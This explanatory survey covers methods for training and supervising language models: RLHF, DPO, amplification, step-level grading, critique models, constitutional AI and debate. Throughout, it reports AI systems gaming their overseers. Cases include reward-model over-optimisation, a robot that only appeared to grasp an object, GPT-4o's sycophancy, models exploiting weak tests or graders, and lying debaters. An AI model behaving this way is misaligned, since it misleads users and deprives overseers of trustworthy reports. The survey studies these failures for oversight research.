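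$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeller chose, $y_l$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the earlier gap of 1.1 requires the two logarithms to differ by 11, so the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's has to grow about 60,000-fold from where it started. A small change in the probability of each word is enough to produce this increase, because an answer may contain hundreds of words.

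DPO is simpler to run and needs less memory because it uses two networks instead of the four in the InstructGPT procedure. In its basic form, however, it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, which early experiments suggest can be a drawback. Ziegler and colleagues found that fixed data worked about as well as fresh data for simple changes of style, but for Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the model trained with fresh comparisons 71 percent of the time. Those experiments used a separate reward model, so the results may not carry over exactly to DPO. Developers can also run DPO in rounds and collect new comparisons between them, though this makes it less simple. Another advantage of a separate reward model is that it can score any number of new answers without more human labels.

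#### Human or AI labels

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labellers' time for summaries of under about 50 words. A second language model can compare answers far more cheaply, and some methods, such as Anthropic's constitutional AI, have it judge them against written principles. The reward model then learns the judging model's mistakes and preferences instead of a labeller's.

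The choice between human and AI labels depends partly on whose preferences the developer wants. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the judgments of about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. AI labels don't remove this problem, because someone has to choose the judging model and write its instructions. Human labels are most valuable for questions of taste or harm, and for checking a sample of the AI labels.

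#### Preferences or checkable rewards

Some tasks don't require human preferences, because software can check whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program passes its tests, and use the result as the reward. This reward is much harder to win through flattery than a person's approval, and it isn't affected by disagreements among labellers. However, a model can still exploit badly written tests.

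Software couldn't check most of what people asked early language models to do. About 57 percent of the customer requests that Ouyang and colleagues used for ranking were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and about 18 percent were for classification or question answering. Coding has since become a larger share of requests, but software still can't check whether a letter of condolence is kind or whether advice suits the person who asked for it.

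Developers now often combine the methods, and some have published the proportions. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released Tülu 3, an open family of models, in late 2024. It trained the smallest model on about 940,000 example answers, then on about 270,000 comparisons using DPO, and then on about 30,000 problems with checkable answers. By this count, comparisons made up a little over a fifth of the total.

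The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on preferences even less for R1, its 2025 reasoning model. The first round of reinforcement learning used rewards that software could compute. The second lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that the model began to exploit them if trained on them for longer. The comparisons came from another DeepSeek model, which judged each pair of answers several times in varying order.

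Counts of examples and training steps only roughly indicate how much each method shapes a model. Both releases are old by October 2026 standards, and companies with closed models rarely publish such figures. But the two cases show that training on preferences can make up less than half of the training after pretraining and still shape how a model writes and behaves in ordinary conversation.

### How RLHF fails

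#### Over-optimising the reward model

A reward model only approximates what people prefer, and a language model optimised hard enough against it will produce answers that exploit its errors. To measure this, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisation models against one reward model, allowing more optimisation each time by weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, people's ratings fell even as the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

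A developer who watches only the reward won't notice the outputs getting worse, because the reward keeps rising. The usual check is to have people judge fresh samples at several points in training and plot their judgments against the KL divergence from the starting model. When the judgments no longer rise with the reward, the developer should stop training or collect new comparisons.

Some errors in a reward model can be predicted and tested for in advance. Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model preferred the improved versions. When the edit made the summary shorter, their larger reward model preferred the improved version only 63 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for human judges. A language model trained against that reward model would probably learn to pad its summaries. Automatic measures can be worse. Optimising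 ROUGE, a standard score that counts word overlap with a reference summary, stopped improving summaries sooner and at a much lower quality than optimising the reward model did.

#### Exploiting the human judge

RLHF can also go wrong even when the reward model predicts people's judgments perfectly, because people approve of things they shouldn't. In the first project, according to OpenAI, a simulated robot meant to grasp an object learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth.

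The examples in language models are subtler. InstructGPT sometimes hedged at length on simple questions, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected it did so because they had told labellers to reward humility. A more serious example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is inaccurate or against their interests.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it conspicuously sycophantic. Users soon found it praising poor ideas, and it could also validate their anger or encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. On 2 May, it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also included several other changes, so the new reward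 may not account for the whole effect.

The new model had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the test and trial results and released it. None of the tests that could block a release specifically measured sycophancy.

Fresh human ratings can reveal an over-optimised reward model, but they were of little use here because the problem was in the ratings themselves. A better test compares the model's answers with a standard that doesn't depend on the user's approval. For example, a tester can ask the same factual question twice, stating a wrong opinion the second time, and see whether the answer shifts towards that opinion.

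### Adoption and the aim that remains

RLHF was in shipped products by 2022, when Ouyang and colleagues described models that OpenAI's customers were using. OpenAI's explanation of the GPT-4o update shows that the company was still training a major product on human approval in 2025. RLHF is also used outside AI safety to make language models more capable. According to Lambert, researchers in practice study it mainly to improve performance on specific skills, and less to match a model to particular values.

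RLHF's success at fitting models to human judgments counts as progress on Christiano's original plan, while its use in commercial assistants is a by-product. However, Christiano expected building real systems to teach alignment researchers something, and Ouyang and colleagues made the same argument for working with a commercial product. They added that a disadvantage of this approach was that it didn't directly address the problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

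The program's harder aim was to supervise AI where people can't judge the output, and RLHF alone doesn't achieve it. As Stiennon and colleagues pointed out, people can catch an inaccurate summary of a news article by reading the article. OpenAI's researchers could correct the robot because they knew its hand was empty. But when a system designs a transit network or writes more software than anyone can read, the people training it may have no way to tell whether the work is good, in which case they will reward whatever looks right. Stiennon and colleagues suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate work that is harder to judge, as Christiano had proposed with amplification.

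## Splitting up hard tasks and having models check answers

Iterated amplification is Christiano's method for training a model on questions that no person could answer or judge alone. A person splits a question into parts, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. A new model then learns to give the combined answer directly. Later researchers used parts of this method separately. They split long tasks into short ones, gave feedback on each step of a model's reasoning, and trained models to point out errors in other models' work.

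### Iterated amplification, step by step

Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for a team made up of a human expert $H$ and several copies of a model $X$. Training repeats four steps:

1. $H$ receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of $X$ answers the smaller question. $H$ can ask several of these, choosing each one in light of the earlier answers.
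3. $H$ combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. $X$ trains to predict that final answer from the original question alone.

At first $X$ answers at random, so it can learn only what $H$ can do unaided. Once it has learned that, $H$ can do slightly more with $X$'s help than alone, and $X$ trains to match what they do together.

One of the test problems works like a row of numbered lockers. Each locker contains a slip with the number of another locker, and the task is to find which locker you reach after following a certain number of slips. Suppose locker 1 points to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 2, 2 to 4, and 4 back to 1. $H$ can open lockers but can handle only two lookups or two subquestions at a time.

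In the first round, the model $X$ can't help $H$. To find where two slips lead from locker 1, $H$ opens locker 1 and finds a 3, then opens locker 3 and finds a 5, which is the answer. $H$ works out the two-slip answers for the other lockers in the same way (from locker 5, it is 4), and $X$ trains on them until it can produce them itself.

In the second round, $H$ wants to know which locker four slips lead to from locker 1. One copy of $X$ reports that two slips lead from 1 to 5, and another reports that two slips lead from 5 to 4. $H$ answers 4, which is correct because the route is 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. $X$ then trains on four-slip answers and can answer those questions without anyone splitting them. A third round would reach eight slips and a sixth would reach 64, though $H$ would still only combine two answers at a time.

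In the real experiment, the stages ran at the same time instead of in separate rounds. Each row had up to 64 lockers in a new arrangement, so the model had to learn to follow slips instead of memorising answers. $X$ saw the whole row, while $H$ saw only the slips it asked for. Across five problems of this type, $X$ learned almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but it needed about twice as much computation per question. The locker problem took about 7,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training on these problems took tens of millions of correct answers.

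However, $H$ was a short hand-written program, so the experiment didn't test whether people can split up real tasks. Christiano and colleagues thought people probably could, because the splitting doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies of a model do only 10 percent better than one, the team still gives the model something better to imitate. But errors can build up. If $X$ is right about two slips 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the team will be right about four slips only about 90 percent of the time.

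The plan always included scalable oversight as well as splitting up tasks. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the human and copies of the model also inspect the model as it changes during training.

### Summarising books in pieces

OpenAI tried the splitting idea on a realistic task, summarising novels. Judging a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel, which would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) instead cut each book into short passages. They trained GPT-3 to summarise the passages, then joined neighbouring summaries and had the model summarise those, repeating this until one summary was left. Labellers compared each summary only with the passage or joined summaries it was based on, so they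 never had to read the whole book.

The team tested the method on 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's. They gave more than 5 percent of the best model's summaries a score of 6 out of 7, and more than 15 percent a score of 5. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events.

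Some of the errors came from the splitting itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. The method also struggles with a slow build-up of love or resentment, because each hint is too small to include in a chapter summary. More training at the upper levels didn't solve these problems. A model trained only on the first small branch of each book did about as well as one trained on all levels.

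This method's origin in iterated amplification is better documented than that of any other technique in this section. Christiano helped manage the project, and Wu and colleagues called their method a specific instantiation of iterated amplification. They simplified it by using a fixed rule to divide the books, so nobody had to think of useful subquestions. They also left out the last step, training one model to do the whole task at once. Other researchers had already summarised long documents in stages, so the program's main contribution was to collect human feedback at every level.

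Later models can take in an entire novel at once, which removes one reason for splitting it up. But a person would still have to read the book to check the resulting summary, whereas a tree of smaller summaries lets them trace a doubtful claim back to a passage.

### Feedback on each reasoning step

A language model often writes out its reasoning before giving an answer. Outcome supervision rewards it for a correct final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on each step. This should make it harder for a model to get rewarded for bad reasoning, and it identifies the steps that were wrong.

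#### What the comparisons found

DeepMind's *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared two models on school mathematics problems, one trained to imitate people's worked solutions (process supervision) and one trained only on whether its final answers were correct (outcome supervision). They got the final answer wrong about equally often, 22.3 percent of the time for the process-trained model and 23.5 percent for the outcome-trained one. But when the final answer was right, the outcome-trained model had made a mistake in its working in 19.8 percent of cases, compared with 11.4 percent for the other. For example, one of its solutions to a problem about face masks stated that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer.

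The figures for reasoning errors are uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The outcome-trained model's rate ranges from 7.9 percent, if an error counts only when both raters marked it, to 31.7 percent, if one rater is enough. The ranges for the two models overlap.

Uesato and colleagues also trained reward models to grade solutions. To their surprise, a reward model trained only on final answers agreed more often with human judgments of the steps (85 percent) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77 percent). They suspected that recognising a sensible step was easier for the model than solving the problem. They warned that this result might not hold outside mathematics. Bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer in mathematics, but a system that manipulates its users may get higher satisfaction ratings as a result.

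OpenAI ran a larger test, described in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers collected about 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to harder mathematics problems. They used the labels to train a grader that estimates the chance that each step is correct, and scored each solution by multiplying these chances. For example, a ten-step solution with a 0.98 chance for every step scores about 0.82, but if one step drops to 0.3, the score falls to about 0.25.

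For each test problem, the solver wrote many solutions and the grader picked one. The step-level grader picked a correct answer for 78.2 percent of 500 held-out problems. On science and mathematics exams too recent to be in the model's training data, it picked a correct answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a grader trained on final answers and 61.3 percent for taking the solver's most common answer.

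The two main graders had trained on different sets of solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison with smaller models, using the same solutions for each type of feedback. Their large step-level grader stood in for human labellers. Step-level feedback again worked better. They attributed DeepMind's near-tie to its scale, since a little step-level feedback does about as well as a lot of feedback on final answers. They called the result a "negative alignment tax" because the safer method also performed better. However, they used the grader only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver, so they didn't test whether a solver would learn to fool it.

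#### Links to the alignment programs

The motive for process supervision came partly from Ought, whose argument for it both teams cited. Geoffrey Irving, who had proposed debate, was on the DeepMind team. Uesato and colleagues also noted that step-level feedback requires people to understand the steps, and suggested that amplification or debate could help when they don't. Despite these documented links to the alignment programs, process supervision only loosely resembles amplification. In process supervision, a model writes its own steps and a person grades them, whereas amplification divides the question among copies of the model. Researchers had also trained systems on intermediate steps before, under the name "strong supervision".

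#### Labels without people

Having experts label every step is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to label steps automatically. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common one, called Monte Carlo estimation. A model finishes the solution many times from the end of each step, and software counts how often it reaches the known answer. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed from the end of step 3 but only 1 of 16 from the end of step 4, step 4 is probably wrong.

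This takes far fewer resources, but the feedback again comes from the final answer, so it works only when someone already knows that answer. Christiano wanted amplification for questions whose answers nobody knows.

By 2026 researchers had extended step-level grading to other fields. *BioPRM* (2026) presents a grader for the steps of biology protocols and cites related work in medicine. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies a step grader to systems that look up documents as they reason, where a step can be logical but unsupported by the text the system found. It notes that most research on such graders is still in formal reasoning, where logic can settle whether a step is correct. OpenAI's 2023 experiment met the standard for use inside a laboratory because its staff applied the technique to the company's own models. These later papers support only a rating of research use.

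### Models that write critiques

If people can't find the errors in an answer, a model might point them out. Checking an alleged error is usually easier than finding it, just as confirming a reported bug is easier than searching a whole program for it.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) trained a model to criticise summaries and showed eight of its critiques to labellers who were looking for flaws. They tested this on misleading summaries that other people had written, each with a flaw that was hard to spot. Labellers found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without. The help didn't make them much more gullible. The people who had written the misleading summaries considered 71 percent of assisted labellers' critiques valid, compared with 73 percent of unassisted labellers' critiques.

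Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried the method on computer code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. They also gave the contractors a critic model and asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. They could judge more easily which critiques were useful because they already knew about one serious bug. The team used the rankings to train CriticGPT, a relative of GPT-4, by the same RLHF procedure as ChatGPT.

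CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They came from OpenAI's usual pool of contractors, and McAleese and colleagues thought some people could surely do better. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that labellers had rated flawless, even though most of those tasks didn't involve code.

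CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead reviewers into changing correct code. When made to write longer critiques, it caught more real problems but also invented more and added more nitpicks. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft often deleted some of its comments and sometimes added their own. Their critiques were more thorough than those of people working alone, and caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT while including fewer invented ones than it did.

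Saunders and colleagues, who trained models to write critiques, took the idea of AI help for human judges from amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling. In recursive reward modelling, models trained on simpler tasks help people evaluate harder ones. Jan Leike, who led the 2018 work on reward modelling, was on the teams for book summarisation, critiques, step-by-step feedback and CriticGPT. CriticGPT's training examples came mostly from OpenAI's own RLHF pipeline, so critiques were in use at OpenAI by 2024.

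### Constitutional AI and model graders

A critic model helps a person judge an answer. Anthropic also let a model make some of the judgments. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers without using human labels for harmfulness. They used about ten written principles, which they called a constitution, to guide the training.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" began with a model that would help with almost anything, including breaking into a neighbour's wifi. The model answered a harmful request, criticised its answer according to one of a set of written principles, and rewrote it. After several rounds of criticism and rewriting, researchers fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. That model then wrote pairs of new answers, and a model chose the better answer in each pair according to a principle. These choices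 replaced human comparisons of harmfulness in otherwise ordinary RLHF, while human comparisons still taught the model to be helpful.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than earlier ones trained on human harmfulness labels, at the same level of helpfulness. It also explained its objections to harmful requests, whereas the earlier assistants had often been evasive. Developers could change the rules by editing a short list instead of collecting tens of thousands of new labels.

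Bai and colleagues called the method "an extreme form of scaled supervision". They used "scaling supervision" to mean using AI to help people supervise AI with less but higher-quality human input. They saw RLHF as a first step toward this, since its reward already comes from a model. They also said the approach would work for more capable systems only if the supervising model also became more capable and kept to the intended goals, and they worried that automating decisions could obscure how those decisions were made.

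Constitutional AI therefore has the same aim as scalable oversight and was developed directly from RLHF. It resembles amplification less closely. Both use a model's own work to help train the next model, but constitutional AI doesn't split questions into parts or have a person combine the results.

A model grader is any model that scores answers during training or testing. Developers often give it a rubric, a written list of criteria. For a medical question, the criteria might be naming the right drug, giving a safe dose and explaining when to see a doctor. A constitution is a rubric general enough to apply to many questions.

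AI labs were still using model graders in training in 2025, as DeepSeek did for R1. It is harder to tell how much the largest American companies rely on rubrics or step-level graders in 2026.

### When the grader shares the model's blind spots

A grader that resembles the model it grades may make the same mistakes. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them, so that the critic could detect any flaw the writer could. But the critic also lacks any fact the writer lacks. They also found that their models could often detect that an answer was flawed without being able to explain the flaw to a person, with no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models.

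People don't reliably make up for a weak checker. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers difficult questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, along with answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4. All of them could research the answers online, and half also got research questions from the same model, meant to help them check its claims. The research questions didn't help overall, and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong.

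In a preliminary experiment with an older model, the model alone was right 75 percent of the time, while people who could question it were right 69 percent of the time. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and co-authors, in which people working with a model had outscored both people and models working alone. They suggested that on factual questions, participants may have answered what they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy can raise scores even if no one catches the model's mistakes.

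These results show that people defer too much to a model, but they don't isolate the effect of shared blind spots, because no group got guidance from a different model. Recchia and colleagues also cautioned that they tested only simple oversight methods. The CriticGPT results are more encouraging, perhaps because its reviewers could run the code.

Step-level graders can be over-optimised, like the reward models in RLHF. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained on a step-level grader's scores can exploit its quirks without reasoning any better. Such graders can also fail on unfamiliar work. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing step-level graders usually did poorly on mathematics harder than the standard problem sets, and did worse than language models simply prompted to criticise each step.

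Researchers have tried several remedies. Some graders now write out their reasons before scoring a step so that a person can check them, although the reasons come from the same model as the score. Planted errors, like those used to train CriticGPT, let researchers test a critic without relying on its own opinion, and contractors can choose the kinds of errors it tends to miss. But a person has to think of each error, so planted errors are a poor test for mistakes that no person would notice.

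Another remedy is to replace the learned grader with software wherever possible. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes automatic checks that each step returns its declared type of result, and cites work that uses formal verification tools to label steps. A model can't pass these checks through persuasive wording. But a step that should return a number can pass even if the number is wrong, and software can't check many of the judgments required to design a transit network.

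## Debate between models as a way to supervise them

A critic model can be wrong, and a person who relies on its critique may not notice. Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, lets the criticised model reply. If the method works, a judge can reward the right answer to a question they could not have answered alone.

### The debate game

One round goes like this:

1. Two models receive a question, and each states an answer.
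2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gets a reward and the loser an equal penalty, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make winning more likely.

Both debaters can be copies of one model, which then improves by playing against itself, as programs for Go and chess have done. Having people judge every round would take too much time, so Irving and colleagues suggested training another network to predict the judge's decisions, much like the reward model in RLHF. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate, ideally with answers it could have defended in one.

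Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues tested this informally with photographs of cats and dogs. Two people who could see a photograph argued about which animal it showed, in front of a judge who couldn't see it, and each could reveal a single pixel. Suppose the honest player says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green, perhaps as a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each excuse commits the liar to more claims about the picture, until the players disagree about one pixel, which the honest player can reveal. Irving and colleagues reported that lying was extremely difficult when the players knew how to play.

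A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. Suppose two models debate where someone should go on holiday, and one suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each model picks the objection likely to be hardest to answer instead of listing beaches, weather and prices, so the judge sees each suggestion tested at its weakest point. For this to work, a model must be able to win by refuting just one of its opponent's claims, even if the others hold up. Human judges may find that rule unnatural and still believe a dishonest model because they found another of its claims more moving.

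### Settling a long argument with one step

Irving and colleagues used the problem of counting prime numbers to explain why short debates are powerful. In a small version, the question is how many primes there are up to 16. The answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice claims seven. The judge can add but has time to test only one number, so Alice must support her total by splitting the range in half and giving a count for each half. Her opponent, Bob, then says which half is wrong.

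| Range in dispute | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | What Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge divides 15 by 3, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but her counts have to add up to seven, so her count for at least one half of the range is always false. If she had said six, she could have given true counts at every split, and Bob could not have won. Each split halves the range, so it takes only 20 splits to get from about a million numbers to a single one to test.

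Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they take to solve, gives an idea of how far this could go. Let $H$ be a judge limited to "polynomial time", meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Answering a question $q$ alone, the judge can compute only $H(q)$. Problems of this kind form the class P. If a model proposes an answer $x$ and the judge checks it, the judge can settle any question of the form

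$$\exists x\; H(q,x)$$

which reads "there is an $x$ that the judge accepts". This is the class NP, which contains problems whose solutions are easy to check once somebody has found them. An opponent who may raise any objection $y$ changes the question to

$$\exists x\,\forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

or "there is an $x$ that the judge accepts whatever the objection". Every further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate between perfect players can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Perfect play at Go, with a limit on the number of moves, is one example.

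Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy. The proof assumes debaters who always find the best move and a judge who applies the rules without error. Real judges tend to accept arguments for things they already believe, which Irving and colleagues listed among their main worries.

### How to run a debate experiment

To test debate, an experimenter needs questions with known answers to score the judge against, and a judge who can't easily answer them alone. The simplest way to arrange this is to hide information from the judge. Many studies use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. The debaters read the story, while the judge sees only what they quote from it. This setup favours debate, because an honest debater can often win by finding the right quotation, which wouldn't help a judge who had all the facts but couldn't follow the reasoning.

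The alternative is to show the judge everything and use debaters that are better at the task than the judge, such as large models arguing in front of a small one. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for, but the debaters may not be much better than the judge, in which case a null result shows little about debate.

The experimenter also needs a baseline. Comparing debate with judges who answer without help shows how much debate adds overall, but almost any useful information would improve on unaided judgment. Researchers therefore often compare debate with consultancy, which *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes as one model arguing for an answer and responding to a weaker judge's questions. In the usual version, the experimenter assigns the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

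That assignment makes consultancy easier to beat. Suppose a model knows the right answer 75 percent of the time. If the experimenter assigns the sides, a judge who believes everything the consultant argues will be right only 50 percent of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it thinks is correct, so the same judge will be right 75 percent of the time. Open consultancy is closer to how people use AI today, but it is a weaker test of whether judges can catch a model that is trying to mislead them.

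The debater who speaks last can make a claim that the other can't answer, so some experimenters have both sides speak at once. Model judges tend to favour long answers, which lets a debater win by writing more. Assigning sides ensures that the judge has a lie to catch, but in the original game neither model has to lie, and both may defend the same answer.

Judge accuracy can mislead if a test has unequal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. When 70 percent of the proposed answers are correct, a judge who accepts all of them scores 70 percent without reading anything. Experimenters can avoid this by balancing correct and incorrect answers, or by scoring the judge separately on each.

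### Results with human and model judges

The 2018 proposal included one small experiment, on images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a network to recognise a digit from a few visible pixels, then had two programs take turns revealing pixels to it, one to support the true digit and the other to support a false one. The network recognised 59.4 percent of digits from six random pixels. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of the time. This figure fell to 74.4 percent when the dishonest program didn't have to name a false digit in advance.

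In the first tests of debate in words, Alicia Parrish and co-authors (2022) had people argue over QuALITY questions for one or two turns. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work and reports that the debates didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a study led by Julian Michael, used the same question set with stronger human debaters and hid the story from the judges. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. They made many of their mistakes in consultancies because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. But debate didn't help in the same way when GPT-4 argued in place of humans.

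Akbir Khan and co-authors (2024) then got better results from language models. Strong models that had read a story debated questions about it in front of judges who hadn't. Model judges chose the right answer 76 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for a simple baseline, and human judges 88 percent, compared with 60 percent. Human judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. This should happen if lying is harder than refuting a lie, because extra skill then helps the honest debater more.

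Later in 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and problems that combine text with images. In the team's paper, *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, weaker models judged stronger ones, often with access to all the information. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks, and sometimes none.

Michael's team had used judges with no strong opinions about the questions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), by Rahman and co-authors, tested the harder case of judges who held mainstream or sceptical views on the topics, which were COVID-19 and climate change. Debate raised human judges' accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points over consultancy. However, the single adviser in consultancy argued for the right answer only half the time, which made it easier for debate to do better.

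A much simpler debate format helped less in the preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues. People who could only question a language model were right 69 percent of the time. Half of the 192 participants also read a model-written argument for each of the two possible answers, and they were right 73 percent of the time. The model alone scored 75 percent, so they did no better than they would have by copying its answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test in which a scalable oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant, but they cautioned that they had not tested debates of several turns. Recchia also worked with Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues on *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (2026).

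Results for human judges may not carry over to the models that often stand in for them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports mixed results for model judges, though the commercial models differed little in ability. The researchers could give a model judge a mistaken belief only by instructing it to answer from an assigned perspective, which is a poor substitute for a belief someone really holds.

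### Why the results disagree

Whether the judge can see the source text explains a large part of the disagreement. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) points out that debate's advantage in the QuALITY experiments weakens when the judge can see the passage. Some of the benefit therefore comes from finding evidence rather than checking reasoning. That could still help, for example, a manager with no time to read a long report. But Khan's 88 percent is weak evidence that debate would help someone judge a proof they can't follow.

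Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. They paired stronger debaters with weaker judges on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and the judge decided whether it was correct. They used open consultancy as the baseline and scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions.

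Debate raised this score by 7 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It had no measurable effect for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's points without checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the three researchers acknowledged, but a developer can measure both conditions before relying on a debate.

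Their experiment is weaker evidence for debate than its title suggests. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so nearly all the benefit came from one independent critique, much like those that OpenAI had trained models to write. The critic could also agree with the solution. In a discussion collected with *When does debate help a weak judge*, one commenter objected that this "doesn't sound like adversarial debate", and the respondent conceded the point. Rebuttals might still matter in training, where a critic can learn to exaggerate if nobody answers it.

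The relative strength of the judge and debaters also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports that on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, judges did better as their general ability increased, while debaters' results stayed about the same. According to Elasky and colleagues, the same research found that debate did best of four kinds of oversight at a fixed gap in strength, but that all four worked less often as the supervised system became stronger. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that experiments designed around debate don't generalise to other oversight methods, so a good score for debate doesn't show that it is the best method.

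### Training models to win debates

Most of these experiments used models not trained to debate, although the 2018 proposal was for a training method. Anthropic's research with models at the level of Claude 2 was an exception. According to the summary in *Arguing for the truth*, reinforcement learning and picking the best of several attempts both produced more compelling arguments, which helped judges assess the debates better.

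*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports a similar benefit on QuALITY, with debaters trained using direct preference optimisation. But *NYU debate training update* describes preliminary experiments at New York University in which judge accuracy rose with the debaters' skill even in baselines without debate's distinctive features. Better debaters may present better evidence even without an opponent.

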